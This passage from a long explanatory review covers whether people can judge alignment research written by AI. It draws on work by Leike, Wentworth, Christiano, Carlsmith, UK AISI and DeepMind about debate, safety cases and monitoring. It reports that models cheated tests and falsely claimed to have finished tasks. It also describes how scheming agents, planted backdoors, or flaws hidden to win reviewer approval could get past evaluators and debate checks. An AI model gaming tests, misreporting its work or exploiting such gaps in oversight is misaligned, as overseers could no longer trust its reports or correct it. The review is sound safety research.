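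None of these figures measures how often the committees were right. Two committees can agree because both missed the same error, or disagree about a paper with no errors because one finds it dull. NeurIPS's *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* found that even co-authors disagreed about the quality of their own papers, and suggests that there may be no objectively right answer. Whether a proof is correct does have a right answer, though, and in some cases one committee found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. Reviewers of alignment research need to catch errors of this kind, and the experiment doesn't measure how often both committees missed one. Leike limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, where success just means that the committee accepts the paper.

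Reviewers may also do worse when most of the papers they read are flawed. Suppose AI systems write 1,000 papers, of which 100 are sound, and reviewers accept 80% of the sound papers and 10% of the flawed ones. They would judge 89% of the papers correctly. But they would accept 80 sound papers and 90 flawed ones, so more than half of the papers they accepted would be flawed.

Leike also argues, without relying on these examples, that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find the solution again. That would be bad, but it is not evidence that evaluation is easy. Leike even describes a similar situation, in which alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress. This suggests that his principle is safer to apply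 to experiments and proofs than to the conceptual questions on which he also wants AI help.

### Work that is harder to check than to produce

Leike concedes that the principle has exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether an encrypted file contains one. Cryptography depends on tasks like these.

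Some alignment research could be hard to review, especially if its author wants to deceive the reviewer. Training a model involves random choices, and someone who controls only those choices can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input sets off. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick could read the training code carefully and find nothing wrong. An honest mistake is easier to find because nobody has tried to make it hard to see.

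Leike is also unsure whether evaluating work is still easier than producing it when the reviewer can't run it. The pharmacist can try the dosing program on invented patients. But if a program might attack the computer it runs on, she has to understand it before she starts it. Leike says it could then be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find a hidden flaw in it. He cites Rice's theorem, which says that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behavior.

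The last exception is knowledge that a model can't explain. Leike gives the example of an AI system that is very good at predicting biological processes and uses this ability to design a drug, but can't explain why the drug works. Human trials would show whether it helps, but not whether it has side effects that take many years to appear. An equally capable assistant couldn't explain the drug either, so people would still be worse at judging drugs than the system is at designing them.

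### The cost of throwing work away

For work like this, Leike proposes that people mistrust what the model does and "discard it if we can't rigorously evaluate it". Suppose a model writes code that works only if a certain number is prime, and the model has a reliable sense that it is but no evidence. An assistant can point out that the evidence is missing. The reviewer doesn't need to know whether the model is right or trying to slip in a bug, because she discards the code either way.

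The rule protects her only when she recognizes that she can't evaluate something. With the hidden backdoor, she would believe she had evaluated the code rigorously and would keep it. The rule therefore assumes that reviewers know the limits of their own judgment. Leike gives no evidence that they do, and the crowdworkers who could abstain in the two-turn debate experiment were not good at recognizing those limits.

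Some of the discarded work would have been good. Leike calls the disadvantages of using only trustworthy methods an alignment tax. Developers might have to use slower code than the model could have written, and where no other method works, people would have to do the task themselves. He argues that a high alignment tax is acceptable for an automated alignment researcher because it does not compete with other products and only has to be more useful than hiring more people.

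By Leike's figures, a paper takes people 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review. If they only had to review papers, they would get through about 83 times as much research as when they wrote the papers themselves. If they discarded one paper in ten and did that research themselves, the average human time per paper would rise to 112 hours, and they would get through only about nine times as much. That would still be a large gain, but far below the hundredfold or thousandfold increase Leike hoped for. The loss would be greater if the discarded papers were the most original ones, since people may not be able to do that research at all.

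Developers might also be unwilling to delay a release. Leike told Filan he worried about a situation in which a company has a system that is probably aligned and could earn a billion dollars a week. A few experts are still concerned, so the company waits. Their tests are inconclusive, they ask for more time, and the pressure to release the system grows. Filan added that waiting could also reduce safety, if the system could have been doing alignment research. Leike agreed, and said the way to avoid this was to get very good at measuring how aligned a system is.

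### After the Superalignment team

Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded their team less than a year into its four-year project. Leike moved to Anthropic to keep working on how to align an automated alignment researcher, and Anthropic researchers still cited the 2023 announcement in their 2026 work on automating alignment research. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* later adopted Leike's term "minimal viable product" for AI that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. It begins with the problem of evaluating such an AI's work when the AI is not trying to deceive anyone.

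## The dispute over whether people can judge alignment research

OpenAI's plan needed reviewers who could tell good alignment research from research that only looks good. Researchers began arguing about whether people can do this as soon as Leike posted the idea in 2022, and they still disagree. Some think reviewers' judgment is imperfect but good enough to build on. Others think AI systems would learn to produce bad research that reviewers approve.

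### Research that only looks good

The argument began on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that imperfect evaluators gain little by handing alignment research to AI. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of the debate method, replied that the ability to evaluate is a matter of degree, and that how much people gain depends on how well they can evaluate.

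Wentworth started from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes a worse guide once people aim for it. Training on reviewers' approval would therefore also reward fooling them. He asked readers to imagine every possible ten-page document. Among those that a reviewer would think were good alignment proposals, he expected very few to be good, because being good is an additional and complicated requirement.

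Another commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ documents look promising to a reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. A promising document picked at random then has about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of being correct. More careful review helps little. The commenter guessed that 2¹⁵⁰ documents might still look promising to Christiano after five years of study, and only about one in a quadrillion of those would be correct.

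Christiano answered that the same counting argument applies to human authors. It would mean that almost everything people write to look like good alignment research is persuasive but bad, which he thought was only partly true. He agreed that fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work when a review is short, but he expected good work to become the easier way to win approval in a long review where well-informed critics point out holes. He also thought it obviously wrong to claim that improving evaluators doesn't help until they are almost perfect.

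Wentworth agreed that this last point was a crux of their disagreement. He had also argued that human authors can observe their own thinking, so they can trust how they arrived at a proposal as well as the proposal itself. An AI system may think so differently from people that it would find it easier to fake a humanlike line of reasoning than to actually reason that way.

Counting documents assumes that an author is equally likely to write any promising one, which isn't true of people or AI systems. The result depends on how often the author writes sound and flawed work, and how often reviewers accept each. Suppose again that AI systems write 1,000 papers, 100 of them sound, and that reviewers accept 80% of the sound ones.

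| Share of flawed papers that reviewers accept | Sound papers accepted | Flawed papers accepted | Share of accepted papers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 1% | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 80% | 80 | 720 | 10% |

The first two rows show Christiano's point. Reviewers who accept one flawed paper in a hundred, though still imperfect, get far more from delegation than reviewers who accept one in ten. The last row shows Wentworth's worry, that training has taught AI systems to write flawed papers that look as good as sound ones. Approval then carries no information, even if reviewers are as careful as before, because accepted papers are no more likely to be sound than the rest. The two disagree about whether reviewers, with help, can find flaws faster than training hides them. One commenter suggested avoiding some of the pressure to hide flaws by training models to imitate existing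 alignment research instead of rewarding them for approval.

Leike distinguished two claims in the same discussion. The strong claim is that people can pick out the good proposals, or at least never accept a bad one. Rejecting good ones matters less, because AI systems can write more. Leike thought the strong claim was probably false, though it might hold for the first systems that do useful alignment research. He was optimistic about the weaker claim, that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at writing them. The weaker claim could be true even if reviewers still accept many bad proposals.

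Wentworth also argued that evaluation is easier in fields such as mathematics and physics because they have precise definitions of the things they study, which alignment researchers don't yet have. Christiano replied that people can recognize a good definition much more easily than they can come up with one.

Another commenter pointed to AES, a widely used encryption method. The commenter guessed that designing AES took about a tenth as much work as learning which attacks an encryption method has to withstand. Nobody has yet proved that AES is secure. If alignment is similar, most of the work is learning how to evaluate proposals, and AI systems could be writing them long before people know how to judge them.

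### Carlsmith's three ways of checking research

In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith argues that people can judge some kinds of alignment research much better than others. He sorts research by how people check it. They check some work by looking at whether a number improved, and ordinary empirical science by using experiments and mathematics. Conceptual research is work they can check only by thinking and arguing about it.

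One project can involve all three. Suppose an AI agent finds a training method that cuts how often a model lies on an honesty test from 12% to 2%. To check the number, the evaluator runs the test again. This takes little expertise, though someone must already have chosen a good test. Carlsmith notes that much research on making AI more capable works this way, and that some alignment research can too, such as efforts to reduce sycophancy or cheating.

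The evaluator may then wonder whether the model has become more honest or has learned to recognize the test. She can find out by writing questions that look different and seeing whether the improvement persists. Much like a reviewer in biology, she needs to know how to run a fair experiment, which other explanations to consider, and what each predicts.

She may also have to decide whether the model, while running a power grid, would stay honest if it could take control by lying. She can't safely test this, so she has to reason about it without seeing the result. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly poor record on such questions, which is why they still disagree so widely about philosophy, politics and the future. Philosophers agree more about which work is good than about which answers are right, but he still considers their level of disagreement a reason for pessimism.

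Carlsmith classifies ideas by how people check them, however original they are. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test it with mathematics and observations.

Carlsmith is optimistic about the other two kinds mainly because scientists have made clear progress and often agree about it. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can examine and alter a model's internals and repeat experiments at computer speed. Companies also have a commercial reason to get better at evaluation, because they will face similar problems when they automate AI development or medical research. Carlsmith warns that their solutions may come too late. Mistakes may also be more serious in alignment, since a company can repeat a failed training run but may not get a second chance after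 relying on a flawed safety argument.

The task Carlsmith has in mind is also easier than judging superhuman research. Evaluators have to judge work at the level of the best human experts, and for most of the essay he assumes that the AI systems aren't scheming against them. People already judge colleagues' work at that level, but they usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good research, and they may not have it for an AI system. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because he doubts the suspect could have invented it. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence.

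Carlsmith therefore wants evaluators to study the system as well as its work. They would test how its behavior carries over from easy tasks to harder ones and search its internal workings for signs of deception, much as OpenAI's 2023 plan proposes.

Carlsmith concedes that a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use, is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He proposes to automate empirical research first and use it to improve the methods for judging conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system as good as the best alignment researchers without relying on major conceptual advances they can't test. If he is wrong, they may need AI help with conceptual research before they have a good way to check it.

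### How an assessment can mislead when no AI is scheming

Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of UK AISI are more pessimistic. Their May 2026 paper, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, examines a plan in which each AI agent helps people align the next. They argue that the plan could fail even if the first agent isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal).

The plan ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. Developers deploy the agent if the assessment shows low risk, so the estimate has to be calibrated. If they estimate a 1% risk of scheming for each of many agents, about one in a hundred should turn out to be scheming. When the next agent will do alignment research, the assessment also has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research.

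Bowkis and colleagues then argue that nobody can produce the assessment without doing hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Researchers can't test whether an agent would cause serious harm by giving it the chance, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and have to judge what that evidence implies. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence and decide which research to pursue. But a task without clear criteria can still be easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photo shows a bus, so the argument also needs evidence that people judge these tasks badly.

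Bowkis and colleagues offer mostly historical evidence. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. This shows that experts can share a mistake for decades, but it doesn't show how often alignment researchers do. Physicists eventually corrected the mistake because they could keep testing their ideas. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on correcting mistakes this way, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead to the deployment of a dangerous agent before anyone finds the error.

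They expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find than human errors, both because of the pressure to win approval and because AI systems make mistakes people would not. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested would learn the test's purpose. A reviewer might never think to check the file name. Copies of one model are also likely to share mistakes, and they may produce more research than people can read carefully. Their solutions may also rest on arguments that people can't follow.

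Current models make errors. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, so these figures are better evidence that AI systems will make mistakes than that reviewers will miss them.

The plan can fail even if no agent schemes. If an agent learns from flawed human judgments and reviewers who make the same mistakes approve its work, the developers will believe that they have aligned the next agent when they haven't. This is more dangerous than failing to find a solution, because developers who know they have failed can wait.

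### Ten papers and one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming but all depend on the same theory of how agents behave. They use this example to show how correct results can add up to an overconfident assessment.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming. Each paper reports one test, and the agent passes all ten. An agent that isn't scheming always passes. According to the theory, a scheming agent passes each test half the time, so it would pass all ten with probability 1/1,024. If the evaluator trusts the theory completely, she calculates the chance that this agent is scheming as

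(1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and that a scheming agent would pass every test. The probability that a scheming agent passes all ten is then 0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or about 0.101, and the chance that this agent is scheming becomes

0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9%.

The risk is more than 90 times what the evaluator first calculated, although every paper reported its test accurately. A thousand more tests of the same kind would still leave the risk at about 9%, because if the theory is wrong, it is wrong for all of them. To reduce the risk further, she has to test the theory, and she will do that only if she notices that all the papers depend on it. She could have an agent pick a few key papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine, but then she would be trusting the agent to know which papers matter.

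### Remedies and the case for learning from mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues think that choosing and training reviewers carefully would help, but probably not enough. They consider two further approaches.

One approach is generalization from easier tasks, which Leike's team was already studying in 2023. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might also become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may learn the wrong thing. To find out whether the skill has carried over, people must either judge the agent's work on the harder task or understand generalization well enough to predict the result.

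The other approach is scalable oversight, which would divide an assessment into parts that people can judge. Bowkis and colleagues point out that recursive reward modeling and debate assume that one person can judge each part correctly. They expect experts to disagree about some parts, such as how relevant an experiment is to the next agent. Dividing the work would still help if each part were easier to judge than the whole, but they call it an open question how far this is true of alignment research. Irving, a co-author who helped invent debate, now doubts that the assumption holds for some of the judgments that matter most.

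Other researchers think developers can learn from mistakes in alignment. Leike, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), says developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former AI safety researcher quoted in the same article, argues that developers can fail many times and recover, because progress is smooth and no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

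If they are right, an incorrect assessment would usually lead to a problem that developers could fix, provided the mistake became visible while models were still too weak to do irreversible harm. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in today's models is often easy to catch, but they doubt that methods tested on weaker models will keep working on models more capable than people. They are closer to Leike on another point, citing him for the view that researchers have made little progress in training AI systems to do hard-to-supervise tasks well.

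### Whether they disagree about people or about tasks

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the work differently, which helps show where the disagreement lies. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once people have decided on a goal. Conceptual research includes choosing the goal and deciding how to measure it. Direct alignment work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data or monitoring it during training.

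Cotton-Barratt classes the design of tests and metrics as conceptual research, although researchers now usually do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part. In the honesty example, an agent may soon be able to find the better training method without help, but someone still has to decide whether the rate of lying on this test is the right number to reduce. Cotton-Barratt expects such decisions to be harder to automate because people have no reliable way to verify progress.

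The two sides mostly agree about experiments. Carlsmith expects people to judge them fairly well, and Bowkis and colleagues count writing experiment code among the tasks with clear criteria, though they warn that even simple-looking tasks involve many small judgment calls. They also agree that people are unreliable judges of conceptual work and that a safety assessment includes some of it. They disagree mainly about how soon the plan depends on such work. Carlsmith hopes to get a lot of useful research from AI systems first, while Bowkis and colleagues argue that even the first assessments depend on hard conceptual judgments.

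Carlsmith and Cotton-Barratt disagree more about what people can judge when it comes to choosing what to measure. Replying to a comment on his essay, Carlsmith grants that people have to understand what they want to measure well enough to notice when one measurement captures it better than another. He thinks experiments give them plenty of feedback on this. Cotton-Barratt is less confident that they do. Each seems right about part of the problem. An evaluator learns that her honesty test was too narrow if a model passes it but lies when she rewords the questions. But she can't learn from any experiment whether a model that leaves out an important fact should count as dishonest.

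David Africa, another alignment researcher, thinks AI can help people come up with formal definitions but can't yet replace their judgment of whether a definition captures the right concern. He doesn't expect this to change within 18 months. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to eventually propose their own metrics. A flaw in one of those metrics would carry over into all the research that used it, so the person who approved it would need to be especially competent.

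Direct alignment work gets less attention in the dispute. For its most ambitious form, Cotton-Barratt imagines an AI system that wants to be aligned and helps decide how its own training should change it. People would have fewer changes to judge, but they would first need to be confident that the system was aligned enough to be trusted to help. An overall safety assessment is meant to answer nearly the same question.

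Wentworth and Christiano disagree about how reliable people's judgment remains when AI systems are trained to win their approval. Dividing the tasks differently doesn't resolve this, because such training could undermine people's judgment of an ordinary experiment as well as of a safety assessment.

### Observations that would favor each side

Part of this dispute can be tested. Carlsmith, like Bowkis and colleagues, suggests giving people work that they can't judge alone but that experts can. In Carlsmith's example, physicists who don't know string theory use an AI system to reproduce recent results that developers kept out of its training data. If assisted nonexperts reached the same verdicts as experts, and continued to do so as researchers trained the AI system harder to win their approval, that would favor Christiano and Carlsmith. If the nonexperts began to accept flawed work nearly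 as often as sound work, Wentworth's worry would look justified. Either result would be weaker evidence about conceptual research, because the test requires questions with known answers, which may be easier to judge.

Researchers could also plant errors. Carlsmith suggests writing subtly bad philosophical arguments, finding people who can't see what is wrong with them, and testing whether AI help changes that. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team look for them with AI help. The hidden errors should include assumptions that several papers share. If reviewers found most of the mistakes in single papers but missed the shared assumptions, Carlsmith could be right to be optimistic about judging experiments, but the overall assessment could still be badly wrong.

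Developers can also get evidence from their own releases. Before each release, they could record how often they expect the new model to cheat or mislead users, and the research behind that forecast. Accurate forecasts for several models in a row would support Leike's view that developers can learn as they go. A failed forecast would support Bowkis and colleagues if several apparently separate pieces of evidence turned out to be wrong for the same reason.

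## Two plans of 2025 and how they state the assumption

Two plans published in spring 2025 identify faulty human judgment as something that could make them fail. In April, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) set out how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper's illustrative definition of AGI is AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In May, researchers at UK AISI sketched the argument a developer would have to make before relying on a system trained by debate. DeepMind's plan is much broader, but UK AISI's specifies more exactly what people have to get right.

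### The evaluator that amplified oversight imagines

Amplified oversight is DeepMind's name for methods, such as debate and recursive reward modeling, that use AI systems to help people judge AI systems' work. Shah and colleagues start from a principle they call informed oversight. If people knew everything an AI system knew when it produced its outputs, and always endorsed the right ones, they could rule out misalignment, which here means the system knowingly causing harm its developer didn't intend.

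Amplified oversight applies this principle to one output at a time. The feedback should be as good as a person could give if they understood all the system's reasons for the output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the decision. Suppose a model writes the hospital's dosing program and knows that its formula gives heavy patients too little of a drug. The pharmacist should judge the program as she would if she knew this too and could think about it for as long as she liked. She can learn about the problem from a second copy of the model, but she still has only one afternoon. The plan therefore assumes that a person with good help and limited time will reach nearly the same verdict as someone with full understanding and unlimited ability to reflect.

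The standard covers only information the system has. If neither the model nor the pharmacist has the information that two drugs interact badly, her approval could meet the standard and still harm patients. Shah and colleagues class such cases as mistakes and leave them to testing and other ordinary safety engineering.

Their main example of what people contribute is a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that it does what the client wanted. If a second AI system points out a flaw in a few lines, a person could quickly judge whether the flaw is real. This adjudication may take more than reading those lines. The evaluator has to know what the client wanted, and she may have to know whether a clause 2,000 pages later cancels the one in front of her.

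Shah and colleagues want people to stay involved in training, evaluation and monitoring so that AI systems uphold human values. They expect people to delegate some judgments as their trust in the AI grows, and call the form of human involvement an open question.

### Five assumptions about AI and a hypothesis about people

The plan begins with five general assumptions: AI development will continue along its current lines, AI abilities will not stop at the human level, nobody knows how soon AGI will arrive, AI research may speed itself up, and abilities will grow without sudden large jumps. None of these is about how well evaluators can judge.

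Two of the assumptions make the evaluator's job harder. Shah and colleagues assume that AI capability has no ceiling at the human level, and infer that supervision becomes more difficult as AI systems surpass their overseers. They also expect AI eventually to do the vast majority of the thinking in safety research, and to do it fast, so people will need to check its results efficiently. The assumption of gradual growth is meant to help by giving developers a chance to find flawed assumptions through testing as they go.

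Shah and colleagues state the assumption about evaluators later, when they explain that amplified oversight reduces hard questions to ones "that we hypothesize can be supervised". They then add that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, for example by favoring longer answers or answers that match their own beliefs, and that harder tasks may bring out biases not yet seen.

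Shah and colleagues suggest avoiding questions on which bias is extreme, or measuring a bias and correcting for it. Suppose evaluators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the extra length is then worth ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, which developers could subtract from the longer answer's score. But to measure this, they need pairs of answers they know are equally good. Longer answers are often more informative, so on questions nobody can answer, developers couldn't tell how much of the preference for them was bias.

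Like the original debate proposal, the plan needs judges above some minimum level of ability. Shah and colleagues call for experiments to find out whether people are above it, but don't say what the level is or how to recognize it. They acknowledge that the reading experiments tested judges who lacked information, not ability. In a 2024 study by Rein that they cite, language models debated code in front of people who had never programmed. Those people were closer to the pharmacist's position, and the results were mostly negative.

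### A safety case for an AI researcher

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Other safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. For the dosing program, the main claim might be that it will not cause a serious overdose in this hospital, and the evidence might include a test on the records of 10,000 past patients. A good safety case also lists defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence, such as the absence of children from those records. The setting matters because a program that is safe where a pharmacist checks every dose could be unsafe where a pump delivers it automatically.

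In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they say nobody could make a strong safety case of this kind with current techniques.

In their setting, the agent works in a datacenter with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and then return something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacenter. The argument that this is safe has four main claims:

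1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a somewhat looser limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

All four have to be true. A developer who was 90% sure of each, assuming the earlier ones held, would be only about 66% sure of the conclusion.

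### How good the human input has to be

Claim 2 depends on the evaluator. Developers can't check most of the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process, M, which is far too large to run. M would produce every possible argument and counterargument and have human judges decide every line of the dispute. Debate follows only one line, but skilled debaters should choose it so that the result is the same. Claim 2 therefore holds only if debate gives nearly the same answers as M and M's answers are mostly true.

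In the theory of debate, the judges' answers are correct by definition, but a safety case needs evidence that they are correct. Since a model would do most of the judging by imitating people, Buhl and colleagues require a bound on people's systematic error relative to the truth and another on the model's systematic error relative to people. They allow random errors, which should average out over training.

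Buhl and colleagues give no number for either bound, and their defeaters include the question of how low is low enough. They suggest testing people in trial debates. In mathematics, researchers could compare the judges' verdicts with the right answers, as Liu and colleagues did with detective stories. But people who judge mathematics well may not do as well on questions without known answers. For those questions, researchers could check whether verdicts look reasonable and whether judges show known biases, but they would miss any bias they didn't know about.

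Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case to secure. They are tentatively optimistic that developers can improve this input by giving judges better tools, choosing the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block claims that people tend to get wrong.

Some error is tolerable because the setting limits what one error can do. Let ρ be the most harm a single decision can cause, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and T the total number of decisions. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a developer could aim to show that the total harm, compared with a perfectly aligned system, grows no faster than

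ρk√T + ρε′T,

apart from a constant factor. The first term is the cost of the agent's behavior drifting before retraining corrects it, and the second is the cost of the errors that remain after training. With illustrative values of ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 2%, the terms compare as follows.

| Decisions | Harm from drift | Harm from remaining errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

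The harm from drift falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per decision, while the harm from remaining errors stays at 0.02. Retraining more often reduces only the harm from drift. If ε′ includes the judges' systematic errors, the developer has to make those errors rare enough, or each decision harmless enough, that the resulting harm is acceptable for as long as the agent is in use.

### Following one shared mistake through the argument

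Suppose the agent reports that a new training method makes models more honest. A model answered 12 of 20 test questions honestly with the old method and 15 with the new one. The debate is over whether this is good evidence of an improvement. If the method made no difference, a gap this large would still occur by chance roughly four times in ten. But suppose most judges trust small samples and say the evidence is good.

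M would give the wrong answer here because it relies on the same kind of judge to answer the same question. Debate would faithfully reproduce that answer, and a model that imitated the judges perfectly would repeat their mistake. Claim 2 could then fail on every question that depends on a small sample, even if the debate protocol worked as designed.

The other claims don't correct this mistake. If claim 1 holds, the agent has become very good at winning, so it will have learned that small samples persuade judges. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that exploring more strategies won't necessarily improve results if the reward is bad. Retraining, which supports claim 3, uses the same judgments and would reward the mistake again.

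Claim 4 depends on how many errors occur together. Suppose one run of the agent involves 500 actions, and sabotaging the research would take 20 bad ones. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 1%, the agent would make about five per run, and 20 or more in fewer than one run in a million. But the average would also be 1% if all the errors fell in one run out of 20, where a fifth of the agent's actions depended on something the judges misunderstood. That run would contain about 100 errors. Buhl and colleagues propose to calculate the risk from a range of possible error rates, which could allow for such runs, but only if the developer suspected that they exist.

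Before anyone uses the agent's paper, the developers have a version of the model, trained to check the paper, debate it several times. They accept the paper only if it passes every time. Suppose a false paper has a 10% chance of passing one debate. If the results are independent, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing five. If false papers pass only by exploiting a misconception the judges always hold, any paper that passes once will pass all five times, so the chance remains 10%. Buhl and colleagues recognize that a false paper could get through if the judges very reliably missed its error. They argue that the agent couldn't produce such a paper, but a misconception shared by the judges would make producing one much easier.

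Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as damaging as a hostile agent could make it, because they have no good way to tell where the judges fail or what the effects would be. An honest mistake about sample size would probably do less harm than they assume.

### What developers could measure before using a system

DeepMind's standard describes an ideal person, so developers can't compare their evaluators with that person directly. They could test how often assisted evaluators answer correctly on questions with known answers, but the standard sets no threshold for how close to the ideal they must come. Buhl and colleagues state their requirement more precisely, as a limit on one kind of error over the questions that judges will face. A developer could estimate that error in mathematics, but for most questions in AI research, developers following either plan would have to extrapolate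 from cases with known answers.

Shah and colleagues do describe an "alignment stress test", in which a red team takes a property that the safety argument depends on and tries to find a case where it doesn't hold. For example, the red team could write false claims and see which ones assisted evaluators accept. In a related study they cite, researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and asked teams to find it. Several succeeded, but the team without access to the training data failed. Shah and colleagues point out that such tests are better at revealing weaknesses than at proving there are none.

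The plans differ in what developers do if evaluators fall short. DeepMind's plan has a second line of defense, in which developers treat the model as an untrusted insider, restrict what it can reach and monitor what it does. The restrictions still work when evaluators are wrong, but the monitoring may not. Shah and colleagues propose that monitors that use little compute pass suspicious cases to better ones, which may use amplified oversight. An evaluator's misconception that spoiled the training could then spoil the monitoring as well.

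In UK AISI's sketch, if the claim about human input fails, the developer has no valid argument for using the agent. The developer then has a clear reason to stop, but only if it discovers the failure. Prover-estimator debate gives no answer when an argument is too unstable, but it has no similar signal for when the judges are mistaken. Buhl and colleagues also limit the argument to settings where it takes many bad actions to cause a disaster, and they don't expect the most dangerous superhuman systems to be used in such settings.

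### Later work on human error

The UK AISI post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, also from 2025, proposes a way to tolerate human error, which the sketch left open. As before, Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may now overturn the human answers to a small fraction ε of all questions without showing that they are wrong. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only when she has an argument that holds up whichever answers Bob overturns, so her case can't depend on a few answers that people may have got wrong.

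This protects against systematic errors in unknown places, but it may also reject true claims. A commenter pointed out that questions about one topic may be a tiny fraction of all questions. If ε is 1% and questions about a certain drug make up 0.1%, Bob could overturn every human answer about the drug, and Alice might be unable to establish anything about it.

The fraction also depends on which questions developers count. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, and all these errors fall within an unusual 2%, half of which people get wrong. Debaters trained to win may steer disputes toward that 2%. If 80% of debates end there, the judges will be wrong in 40% of debates. Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but they can't infer from people's ordinary accuracy how well people will answer those questions.

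One suggestion in the discussion was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This would base the tolerance on what the system needs to stay useful, and the judges might still make more errors than it allows.

UK AISI has since made human error a research topic for outside scientists through the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million. In the project's *Cognitive Science* agenda, UK AISI asks whether evaluators do better when they discuss their judgments or have more time, and whether developers should give more weight to confident evaluators. Giving them more weight may not help much, since the most confident judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment were no more accurate than the rest. UK AISI also asks researchers to try prover-estimator debate with human participants, which nobody had done when UK AISI wrote the agenda, and to test how much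 small changes in human input alter the result.

New evidence also bears on whether a model can stand in for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared people with AI judges in debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. A model trained to copy particular people might match their judgments more closely than these general-purpose models do. But if debate affects two capable models so differently, a developer can't assume that a simulated judge will respond to arguments as people do.

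*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in other safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while AI researchers have mostly used it to justify deploying an existing system. The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which Buhl and colleagues wrote before anyone had built such a system, to find out what was missing. But it is a good reason to test judges before training begins, because their errors will shape the agent.

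Buhl and colleagues limited the agent to questions about AI research partly because they expected people to be less biased there, though they still expected reasoning errors. Three of the four later wrote *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. If people judge alignment research as poorly as that paper argues, the restriction provides less protection than Buhl and colleagues hoped.

DeepMind has developed its second line of defense. In its new security roadmap, the company acknowledges that alignment may never be fully solved and treats AI agents as potential rogue insiders, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026).

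## What the laboratory programs of 2026 leave to people

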